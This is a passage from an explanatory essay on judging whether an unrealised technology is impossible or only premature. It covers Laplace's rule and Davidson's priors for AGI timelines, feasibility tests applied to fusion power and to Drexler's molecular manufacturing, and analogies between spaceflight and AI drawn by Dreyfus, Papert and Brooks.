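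A more important fault here is that the rule implies any project will eventually succeed if people keep trying. Suppose someone corrects this by giving AGI a 20 per cent chance of being impossible and using Laplace's rule for the other 80. Under the rule, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 1/65. Putting that into the formula as S gives a 94 per cent chance, as of 2020, that AGI is impossible. This drastic conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumption that researchers had an even chance of success in 1956.

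A 2012 passage by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, included in the online copy of Falk and colleagues' chapter, considers how likely 56 years without AI would be under different yearly odds of its arrival. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3 per cent. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent, the probability would be 57 per cent, and with a chance of one in a million, 56 years without AI would be almost certain. The failures are therefore strong evidence against the first figure but do little to show which of the other two is right.

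### Davidson's estimates for AI

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced its assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster has to choose. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model with diagrams. As in Laplace's rule, each trial has the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v).

- 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures. Laplace's rule makes it 1/2.
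- v, the number of "virtual successes", measures how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. If it was 1/100, then 100 failures lower it to 1/1,100 when v is 0.1, to 1/200 when v is 1, and to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson preferred values from 0.5 to 1.
- The starting date determines how many failures count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, a 1 per cent increase in the total work researchers have done, or a 1 per cent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system.

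The first-trial chance matters most. Davidson estimated it from several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the list's omission of failures. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any year. He chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, and called all these arguments fairly weak.

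With a first-trial chance of 1/300 and v equal to 1, the 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only to 1/364, which gave a 4 per cent probability of AGI by 2036. The probability rose to 8 per cent when he measured trials in research work instead of years, and to about 15 per cent when he measured them in computing power, because both were growing fast and would add many trials over the next 16 years.

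Davidson also allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible. If he gave this a starting probability of 20 per cent, the failures up to 2020 raised it to 23 per cent when the first-trial chance of success was 1/300, and to 29 per cent when it was 1/100. The formula at the start of this section gives the same results. Someone who had expected AGI to be hard therefore had little reason to conclude from the delay that it was impossible.

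His final estimate combined the three kinds of trial, with a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson meant these figures as a starting point. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He deliberately left out how well the machines worked. Since then AI systems have passed Turing's test and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Anyone forecasting AI in December 2026 should give such results far more weight than the number of years without AGI.

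A forecaster can set the model's first-trial probability by asking how likely success was in the first 50 or 100 years, and the length of a trial then makes almost no difference. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's guide, called the model useless because a "first trial" with a definite chance of success makes no sense. Nothing in 1956 did look like a single coin toss, but this method doesn't require the forecaster to identify one.

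The assumption that the chance was the same every year is harder to defend, since AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tested versions in which researchers have to solve several separate problems first. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, and the estimate for 2036 rose from 4 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent. Early failure was almost certain in these versions, so it was weaker evidence against later success.

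### When the count begins

Choosing a starting date means deciding which years count as real chances to achieve AGI. This table gives the probability of AGI by 2036 for four starting dates, treating each year as one trial and assuming one virtual success.

| Count starts in | Reason for the date | First-trial chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
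| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth meeting | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 43% | 12% | 5% |

Under Laplace's rule, the estimate varies about 200-fold. But with a first-trial chance of 1/300, it hardly changes between 1956 and 2000, because a forecaster who didn't expect quick success learns little from 44 more years without it.

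In the top row, a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as an attempt at AGI as a year in a modern laboratory. Davidson thought this was wrong and gave early years less weight, based on the world's population, economic growth or technological progress at the time. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then counted as only 139 to 220 trials. With a 1/300 chance of success on the first trial, this raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 0.2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

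The same reasoning applies to spaceflight. If each year without success counts as a failure, a forecaster would have counted about 300 failures by the launch of Sputnik if they started from Cyrano de Bergerac's joke about fireworks, but only 31 if they started from Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket. The later start is more sensible, but it is easier to choose in hindsight than it would have been in 1926.

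### The part that never arrives

A stubborn believer can use locked drawers as an excuse. Whenever a machine fails, he can say that it needs a part that does not exist yet, set S to 1 and leave his belief unchanged. An inventor of perpetual-motion wheels, for example, can keep doing this however many of his wheels fail.

A related objection to Davidson's method was that it would give respectable odds to finding the philosopher's stone. He replied that the inputs would be different, because people had been looking for the stone for far longer, few serious researchers were still trying, and the initial chance that it was impossible should be much higher. Human beings already show that general intelligence is possible. The reply is fair, but it depends on the forecaster choosing the inputs honestly. A believer can make the search look shorter by choosing a late starting date, just as he can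 invent a missing part.

The excuse that something is missing is sometimes true. Alchemists lacked the particle accelerator they needed to turn lead into gold. But no alchemist had identified what was missing, so the excuse would not have helped anyone decide what to build or when to give up.

A believer should therefore have to name the missing part in advance and say how likely success would be once it arrives. Failures count for almost nothing until the part arrives, and in full after that. Suppose he is 80 per cent sure that a machine is feasible, and says that with a better battery it would have an even chance of working within 20 years. The battery arrives, 20 years pass and the machine still does not work. S is now 0.5, and his belief should fall to 67 per cent. If he then names a second part on the same terms and the machine still does not work, his belief should fall to 50 per cent.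 A third such failure should lower it to 33 per cent, the same as after seven empty drawers.

Failure that continues after the missing part arrives can count against a feasible idea. Someone who said in 1850 that the aeroplane lacked only a light engine would have seen that engine arrive by about 1890, followed by more than a decade of hops and crashes. He should have become somewhat less confident, even though the Wrights were about to succeed. Langley had less reason to lose confidence, because he had written in 1891 that the art of guiding a machine was also missing.

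A forecaster may also not know whether the part has arrived. Stone and colleagues had a similar problem with the air search, which found no debris for almost six days. They thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason, so they calculated the chance of finding nothing as 0.7 + 0.3q, where q is the chance of finding nothing if the search had worked properly. A forecaster can use the same method for a part that may be missing. If there is a 70 per cent chance that it is still missing, and only a 10 per cent chance of failure once it exists, S is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. A belief of 50 per cent then falls to 42 per cent.

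The 70 per cent has to come from evidence about the part itself, such as the weight of an engine or the capacity of a battery. A believer who raises the figure because the machine failed counts the failure twice, since the formula already includes it.

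## Telling "too early" from "impossible" in advance

A forecaster can learn little from the failure of a premature idea, so a confident forecast has to rest on evidence about the idea itself. Most of that evidence comes from five tests:

- Does the idea conflict with a well-tested physical law?
- Is there an existence proof?
- Does a calculation show that it would work, with a margin for error?
- Does a small model work?
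- Has someone named the missing part and measured its progress towards the level required?

### How each test can mislead

Only a conflict with physical law can come close to proving an idea impossible. Critics go wrong when they apply a sound law to conditions that an inventor can change. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope cannot separate two points closer together than about half the wavelength of light, or roughly 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre). His law still holds, but only for points that shine at the same time. More than a century later, researchers made neighbouring molecules light up at different times and got pictures about ten times sharper. Showing that a design breaks no physical law proves little, since the same is true of plenty of hopeless designs, including Henson's steam aeroplane.

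An existence proof shows that something is possible under the conditions where it occurs. The heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms, so their flight did not prove that a machine could carry a passenger. The lack of a natural example is weak evidence that something is impossible, because people have built radios and nature has not produced any.

Calculations are only as good as the design they assume, as Campbell's million-ton Moon rocket showed. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Nick Szabo asks for simple designs with conservative margins, using mature, well-demonstrated science. He excludes wormholes, because the physics is too new, and dramatic advances in weather forecasting, because they would need a new theory, not just better engineering. The margins have to be wide because errors multiply. If a result is the product of five numbers, and each is 30 per cent too favourable,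 the result is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times too favourable. A machine designed to be five times as strong as necessary would survive that error, but one designed to be twice as strong would break.

A small model can work without leading to a useful machine, as happened with Langley's steam aeroplanes. Ben Evans' *Not even wrong* compares the Wrights' aeroplane with the Bell Rocket Belt, which could carry a man for 21 seconds. Both looked like toys, but nothing prevented the aeroplane from improving quickly, whereas the belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second. Evans calculates that half an hour in the air would take almost two tonnes of fuel, but this estimate is too low because the belt would also have to lift the extra fuel. With an exhaust speed of 1.2 km/s, the rocket equation gives a take-off mass of e^(9.81 × 1,800/1,200), or more than two million kilograms, for each kilogram that lands.

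If a missing part is improving steadily, a forecaster can estimate when it will be good enough:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(level required ÷ present level)

A part that is 1,000 times too weak and doubles in strength every two years will be strong enough in about 20 years. If the required strength is actually ten times higher, the wait grows by less than seven years, but if the doubling time is actually four years, the wait grows by 20 years. The forecaster may also have overlooked another missing part. Computers reached Moravec's estimate for the brain in 2005, but nobody had the right program. Evans suggested that the known steps toward self-driving cars might end just short of the goal. Waymo's driverless taxis have since progressed further than he feared.

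### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer Eric Drexler developed the calculation test into a method he calls exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compares it with conceptual design, in which engineers sketch a machine before working out the details. Ordinary engineers need a design that a factory can make and somebody will buy. An exploratory engineer only has to show that some machine could do the job, so the machine can be heavier, slower or more wasteful than one that would really be built, in exchange for wide margins. The result is a lower bound on what future technology can do, because later engineers should be able to do at least as well.

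Drexler's favourite precedent is early rocketry. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking skill or experience to build a large space vehicle. But engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure fairly well. Drexler says those who studied the matter were therefore confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

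Drexler fairly names Tsiolkovsky as a pioneer of exploratory design, though rockets left little room for margins. Tsiolkovsky reached the right conclusion despite assuming an optimistic exhaust speed, but a good exploratory design should not depend on that kind of luck.

*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives other examples. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics allowed someone to write the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Turing developed his theory of computers several years before anyone built one.

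None of these analyses could have predicted a date. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler says he explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and not the time-bound results of human actions. The strength of aluminium was the same in 1903 as in 1957, so no calculation based on it could have shown when a satellite would fly. That depended on who wanted one and what they would pay. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle reject the idea that people reached the Moon in 1969 because that was when the technology became available, and cite the crewed designs of the 1930s.

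In his critique at Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agrees with Drexler about what physics allows but not about how soon engineers will achieve it. He guessed that they had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance to full nanotechnology in 27 years, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, those fractions give 63 to 243 more years, so he rounded up. The width of his range is more telling than either end, because he accepted Drexler's physics and his estimates still differed by two centuries.

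### Fusion power

A fusion power station would make heat by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they join only if the fuel is extremely hot, and hot fuel loses its heat quickly. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out how well a reactor has to hold on to that heat. Physicists now use this version of his criterion:

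1. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei in a cubic metre and T their temperature, measured in thousands of electronvolts (keV). Let τ be the confinement time, which is the energy in the fuel divided by the rate at which it leaks out.
2. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which leaves its energy E (3,500 keV) in the fuel. This heats the fuel at a rate of n²RE/4, where R measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature.
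3. The nuclei and electrons together hold an energy of 3nT, so the fuel loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ.
4. The fuel keeps itself hot, or ignites, if the heating is at least as large as the loss, which means that nτ must be at least 12T/(RE).

At 15 keV, or about 170 million °C, R is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres a second, and nτ must be at least

12 × 15 / (2.7 × 10⁻²² × 3,500) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰.

A reactor can meet the requirement in two ways. Magnets can hold a thin gas of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre for about two seconds. Lasers can instead crush a tiny capsule, which must be almost 20 billion times denser because it flies apart after roughly a ten-billionth of a second.

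On 5 December 2022 the laser-based National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy from fusion than it had delivered to the target. It has done so again several times.

| Date | Laser energy | Fusion energy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 MJ | 3.88 MJ | 1.9 |
| 12 February 2024 | 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
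| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

These gains are measured against only the laser light that reaches the target. The lasers draw about 300 MJ of electricity for each shot, so even the best result in the table returned less than 3 per cent of that energy. If a power station's lasers turned 10 per cent of their electricity into light, and its turbines turned 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, it would need a gain of 1/(0.1 × 0.4), or 25, to run the lasers, and a good deal more to have any electricity to sell. The lasers would also have to fire several times a second.

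Progress in magnetic fusion machines shows how a trend can mislead. Physicists compare the machines by multiplying density (n), temperature (T) and confinement time (τ), and ignition at 15 keV requires a product of about 2.9 × 10²¹. The best figure rose more than 10,000-fold between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s, doubling roughly every two years. In 1996 the Japanese machine JT-60U reached 1.5 × 10²¹, and the formula for waiting times would have predicted ignition by about 1998. As of December 2026 no magnetic machine has ignited its fuel. The delay came from construction rather than physics, because each step up had needed a bigger machine and governments took decades to build the next one, ITER in France. ITER is now scheduled to start experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, is building a smaller machine with stronger magnets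 and has said it would start it in 2027.

The Sun and the hydrogen bomb prove that fusion can release energy, but neither is much like a power station. The Sun's core produces only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, and its total output is large because it is enormous. The hydrogen bomb releases plenty of energy but needs an atomic bomb to set it off. A power station also has to make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature, by surrounding the fuel with lithium that absorbs the neutrons. Nobody has yet run a reactor that replaces the tritium it burns. The reactor's inner walls must also survive years of neutron bombardment.

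Controlled fusion that releases net energy is feasible, because people have done it. A fusion power station is very probably feasible too, but the evidence for that is calculation, and as of December 2026 nobody has built one. The Lawson criterion has no bearing on whether such a station could compete with solar panels or ordinary nuclear reactors.

### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler used exploratory engineering to argue for molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would bring reactive molecules together in precise positions. He called these machines assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and gave detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). A review at Fourmilab says opponents found it hard to show that his designs broke any physical law, but the path from existing tools to such machines was unclear.

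The best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". Finney (2001), in the email *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, quotes the main argument:

1. A chemical bond is sensitive to all the atoms nearby, not only to the two it joins.
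2. To put one atom in place, a robot must therefore control every atom around it, with a separate arm for each.
3. The reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so they are too thick to fit. Smalley called this the problem of fat fingers.
4. The atom will stick to the arm that carries it, so the robot often cannot let go in the right place. He called this the problem of sticky fingers.

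The argument shows impossibility only if its second step holds, which is that the machine needs an arm for each atom. Atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine that positions whole molecules can work with fewer arms.

Drexler replied in an open letter, which opens the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He said he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do precise chemistry without them. He also quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

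Smalley took the mention of enzymes literally. He asked where a robot would get them and how it would repair them, and argued that they work only in water and so cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. The claim about water was too strong, since chemists at MIT had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with only a trace of water. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a vacuum, and keeping them apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. If one combination gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the angle, the molecules or the target.

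Smalley ended with his best argument. He agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and make them react, but said the reaction would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing evidence that the reactions that work reliably this way could make up more than "a very, very short list". General principles cannot show that the list is long enough, and neither man had an experiment that could settle the question. In 2004, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said that no scientist he knew of would endorse Smalley's claim about water. That was a fair point against the claim, but it didn't show that any more reactions would work reliably.

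### What chemists have built since

Experiments directly relevant to the argument appeared more than twenty years later. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally images a surface by moving a sharp metal needle over it, but the user seldom knows how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement by standing specially designed molecules on a silicon surface and using each one as a needle to examine a flat silicon chip above it. The molecules also reacted with the chip, pulling single hydrogen atoms off it.

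Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same method to add carbon. They worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

1. They covered the chip with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a pair of reactive sites.
2. They knocked an iodine atom off the top of a tool molecule, which exposed a pair of carbon atoms.
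3. They lined up the carbon with the sites, switched off the voltage and moved the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking an image after each step.
4. When the carbon bonded to the chip, they pulled back. The bond to the tool broke, and the carbon settled across the two sites.

The researchers placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, and joined pairs into chains of four. They placed single pairs correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). The hardest step, completing a second chain beside the first, worked in 27 of 32 attempts (84 per cent).

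Pulling back in step 4 directly tests Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. The carbon nearly always let go of the tool, even though its calculated bond to the tool was about 1 per cent stronger than the competing bond. A simple comparison of the two strengths would have predicted the opposite. Smalley was wrong that stickiness rules out such a machine, but a calculation with so small a margin could not have proved him wrong.

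Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tested Smalley's argument about wrong reactions. On bare silicon, the same kind of tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip, much as Smalley had expected. But when the chemists replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, it pulled out silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77. (A run of 100 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent.) The chemists had changed the conditions and got the reaction they wanted, as Drexler had said engineers could.

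*Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on one team member's website, Somewhereville, says the results resolve a question of feasibility. They do for individual reactions, but the list of reactions is still short, and a factory needs far more reliability. A diamond cube 10 nanometres wide contains about 176,000 atoms, or 88,000 pairs. The failure rate per pair is now 1 in 15. Without a way to correct mistakes, it would have to be below 1 in 127,000 for an even chance of building the cube without any.

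A factory would also have to be fast. Drexler expects each device to perform more than a million operations a second. Even a trillion devices, each placing a million atoms a second, would take about a year and a half to make a kilogram of carbon. Nobody has published a trend in speed or reliability that could be used to estimate a date.

Other researchers are working on different routes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules. Chemists can also fold DNA into designed shapes, but *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that stability and large-scale manufacture remain problems. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal.

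Living cells are full of molecular machines, which proves that molecular machinery is possible. But the physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, points out that cells work on quite different principles from Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering, so they don't prove that his kind is possible. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation, that his proposal does not include a machine that can make any possible object, so showing that such a machine is impossible would not refute his proposal.

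### When nobody has the decisive fact

The tests can use only what people know at the time. When Comte ruled out learning what the stars are made of, he was right that there was no way to get a sample. The German optician Joseph von Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight and seen similar lines in starlight, but nobody knew what they meant. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element produces its own pattern of lines.

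Comte could still have made the weaker claim that nobody knew how to find out what stars contain, which his evidence supported. Instead, he wrote that people would "never" find out, although no physical law prevented it.

Rutherford had better evidence for his doubts about atomic power. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, more than thirty times the energy of a proton fired at half a million electronvolts. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, so the experimenters put in roughly three million times as much energy as they got out.

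Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech in *The Times* and looked for a way round the problem. Nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more. Eighty doublings would produce 2⁸⁰ reactions, enough to use up about half a kilogram of uranium.

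Szilard had specified exactly what a chain reaction needed, an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs, but he did not know whether one existed. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and tested several elements without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there seemed to be no need to maintain it. A few days earlier in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found the first chemical evidence that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. By March 1939 Szilard and others had shown that uranium gives off about two neutrons when it splits.

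In 1933 the question was open, and nobody could have used the five tests to decide between Rutherford and Szilard. Rutherford's calculation was right about protons, and no law ruled out the element Szilard needed. If uranium had given off only one neutron per fission, Szilard's reasoning would have been just as good, but his idea would not have worked.

In the chapter at Fabius Maximus, Clarke imagines telling a nineteenth-century scientist that two pieces of uranium, suddenly brought together, would release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist would have objected that energy cannot come from nowhere. He would have been right about that law, but he did not know that uranium contains a store of energy. A defender of perpetual motion might argue that his wheel also runs on an undiscovered store of energy. If it did, it would be a remarkable engine but not a perpetual-motion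 machine, because it would use up that store as a reactor uses up its fuel.

The table applies the tests to five cases, using only what people knew at the date given. "For" means the evidence favours feasibility, and "none" means there was no evidence either way.

| Test | Spaceflight, 1850 | Spaceflight, 1920 | AI, 1956 | Fusion power, 2026 | Perpetual motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict | Against: energy is conserved |
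| Existence proof | None | None | For: the human brain | Weak: the Sun and the hydrogen bomb | None |
| Calculation with margins | None: the equations existed, but nobody had applied them to space travel | For, with thin margins: Tsiolkovsky and Goddard | None | For the fuel; less certain for a whole power station | Against: no net energy comes out |
| Small working model | Weak: war rockets | Weak: Goddard's powder rockets | Weak: programs that proved theorems and played checkers | For the fuel: a gain of 4; none for a power station | None |
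| Named missing part with a trend | None | Weak: a way to feed the engine, with no trend yet | Weak: storage was improving, but nobody could measure progress on the program | Mixed: higher gain, tritium and tougher walls, with an uneven trend | None that could help |
| Fair verdict at the time | Open | Probably feasible, date unknown | Feasible in principle, method and date unknown | Very probably feasible, cost and date unknown | Impossible |

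## When one technology's history is evidence about another

The five tests use evidence about the idea itself. When that evidence is limited, people often turn to another technology's history. They argue that AI will succeed because spaceflight did, or that it will stall because supersonic travel did.

### What makes an analogy strong

An argument by analogy starts from two cases that share some features. One case has a further feature, and the arguer concludes that the other probably has it too. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, go round the Sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had living creatures as well.

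Counting the similarities between two technologies doesn't show whether one's history is evidence about the other, because the similarities may be irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Paul Bartha illustrates the problem with swans in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

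An extra similarity between two cases can even weaken an argument from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But cold makes life harder, so life was more likely on Mars then.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed stricter conditions in 1966. She required some observable similarity between the cases. The shared features also had to be causally connected to the outcome in the known case, and the new case could not lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once developed a theory of heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid. A fluid keeps its quantity as it flows, but physicists later found that heat does not, which in Hesse's view made the analogy unacceptable.

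Bartha thinks Hesse asked for too much. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that linked his twelve properties to the effect of points, but the suggestion was reasonable, and it was right. In 2010 Bartha proposed two looser conditions:

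- **Prior association:** in the known case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. It can be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof.
- **Potential for generalization:** there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

Bartha wrote the encyclopedia entry, so it favours his own theory over Hesse's. The two theories lead to much the same conclusions about technology, because the connections that matter there are mostly causal.

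Neither theory supports the argument that a mocked idea will succeed because people once mocked Moon travel. Rockets worked because physics allowed it, the missing parts became available and governments paid, not because the idea was early or mocked. Moon travel is a useful precedent only for an idea with similar conditions in its favor.

An analogy can also serve the more modest purpose of showing that an idea deserves investigation. Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made."

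### Spaceflight and AI side by side

| | Spaceflight, from the age of steam | AI, from the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Was the goal clear? | Yes: anyone can tell whether people have reached the Moon | No: people still disagree about what counts as human-level intelligence |
| Did a theory come before the device? | Yes: the rocket equation gave the fuel needed for a given speed | Partly: Turing showed that one machine could run any program, but not which program would be intelligent |
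| Was there an existence proof? | No | Yes: the human brain |
| Could people measure progress? | Yes: in the same units as the goal, such as speed | Only on particular tasks |
| Who paid? | Mostly governments, for weapons and prestige | Governments at first, then mostly companies |
| Did the old machine become the new one? | No: a steam jet is far too slow | Yes: AI runs on much faster digital computers |

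Early failures to reach the Moon gave little evidence about whether the trip was possible, because the technology it required did not exist yet. The same is true of AI's failures in the 1950s, when researchers lacked computing power, data and training methods.

Tsiolkovsky's confidence about spaceflight does not justify similar confidence about AI. He could calculate how fast his rocket's exhaust had to be, and later engineers could check how close they were. AI has no equivalent of the rocket equation. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but nobody knows how low the errors must go for the model to match a person. AI's pioneers had better evidence than Tsiolkovsky that their goal was possible, but much worse evidence about what it would require.

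The history of spaceflight funding is only partly a guide to AI funding. A rocket that reaches 90 per cent of orbital speed falls back to Earth, so it would have few buyers outside the military. An AI system can be worth buying even if it does only part of a job. AI therefore depends less on a government's enthusiasm than Apollo did, though investors can also lose interest.

The last row of the table matters most to anyone who calls present AI a dead end. Better locomotives would not have helped anyone reach the Moon, but better digital computers did bring AI closer, although researchers also had to change the programs.

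### Dreyfus's tree

Critics of AI also use the Moon as a comparison. Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) replied that by that definition, anyone who climbed a tree would be making "tangible progress" towards the Moon.

Dreyfus described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Herbert Simon and his colleagues wrote a chess program that lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Dreyfus also noted that around 1960, experts expected a versatile machine for reading print to arrive soon, while a flight to the Moon was still science fiction. By 1965 the Moon project was well under way, but the reading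 machine was not in sight.

Dreyfus offered two explanations for the slowdown. AI might be like a spacecraft approaching the speed of light, for which each further gain is harder than the last, or like the climber, who will soon reach the top of the tree. Progress would slow in either case, so Dreyfus needed a separate reason to believe that AI was like the climber.

Dreyfus argued that digital computers work through explicit steps, while people can notice what matters without searching for it. A chess player, for example, sees that a rook is undefended before starting to calculate. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and thought computers were well suited to two of them. He expected only limited success in the third, which included chess, and called the fourth, which included riddles and ordinary language, completely intractable. He wrote that significant progress in these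 last two areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus taught, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). By then a chess program had beaten Dreyfus. Papert complained that Dreyfus never said how he measured progress and took the failure of one method as evidence that every method would fail. Dreyfus had also drawn conclusions about all digital computers without asking whether one with a million times the capacity might do better.

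Papert drew his own analogy with aviation. Early aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, but the engineers solving the problems of "supersonic airliners and atomic aircraft" in his day could do neither. He thought outsiders mistook this kind of specialised work for stagnation. Yet the United States had cancelled its nuclear bomber seven years before he wrote, and Concorde would lose money. Specialised work may be a sign of a mature field, but it doesn't show that the field will reach its goal.

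Papert was right about the computers. Dreyfus had listed eight kinds of task in his two difficult areas, including chess and Go, translation, recognising distorted patterns and proving hard theorems. By December 2026 digital computers could do all eight well. But Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his day, which relied on explicit rules.

Dreyfus admitted that people had eventually turned lead into gold and "touched the moon", which an uncrewed probe had done in 1959, but he argued that the alchemist and the climber were working at the wrong level. He was right that AI researchers had to change their approach, but they did not have to abandon the digital computer.

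### Brooks's aeroplanes

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a post from around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared AI to the history of flight. He likened the AI research that began in 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the light engine that made powered flight possible. He expected AI to change the world as much as aeroplanes had. But he compared reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, and thought researchers would have to invent the equivalent of rockets because improving the basic design of current AI for 100 years would not be enough. He called his analogy a more detailed version of the old story about building ever longer ladders to the Moon.

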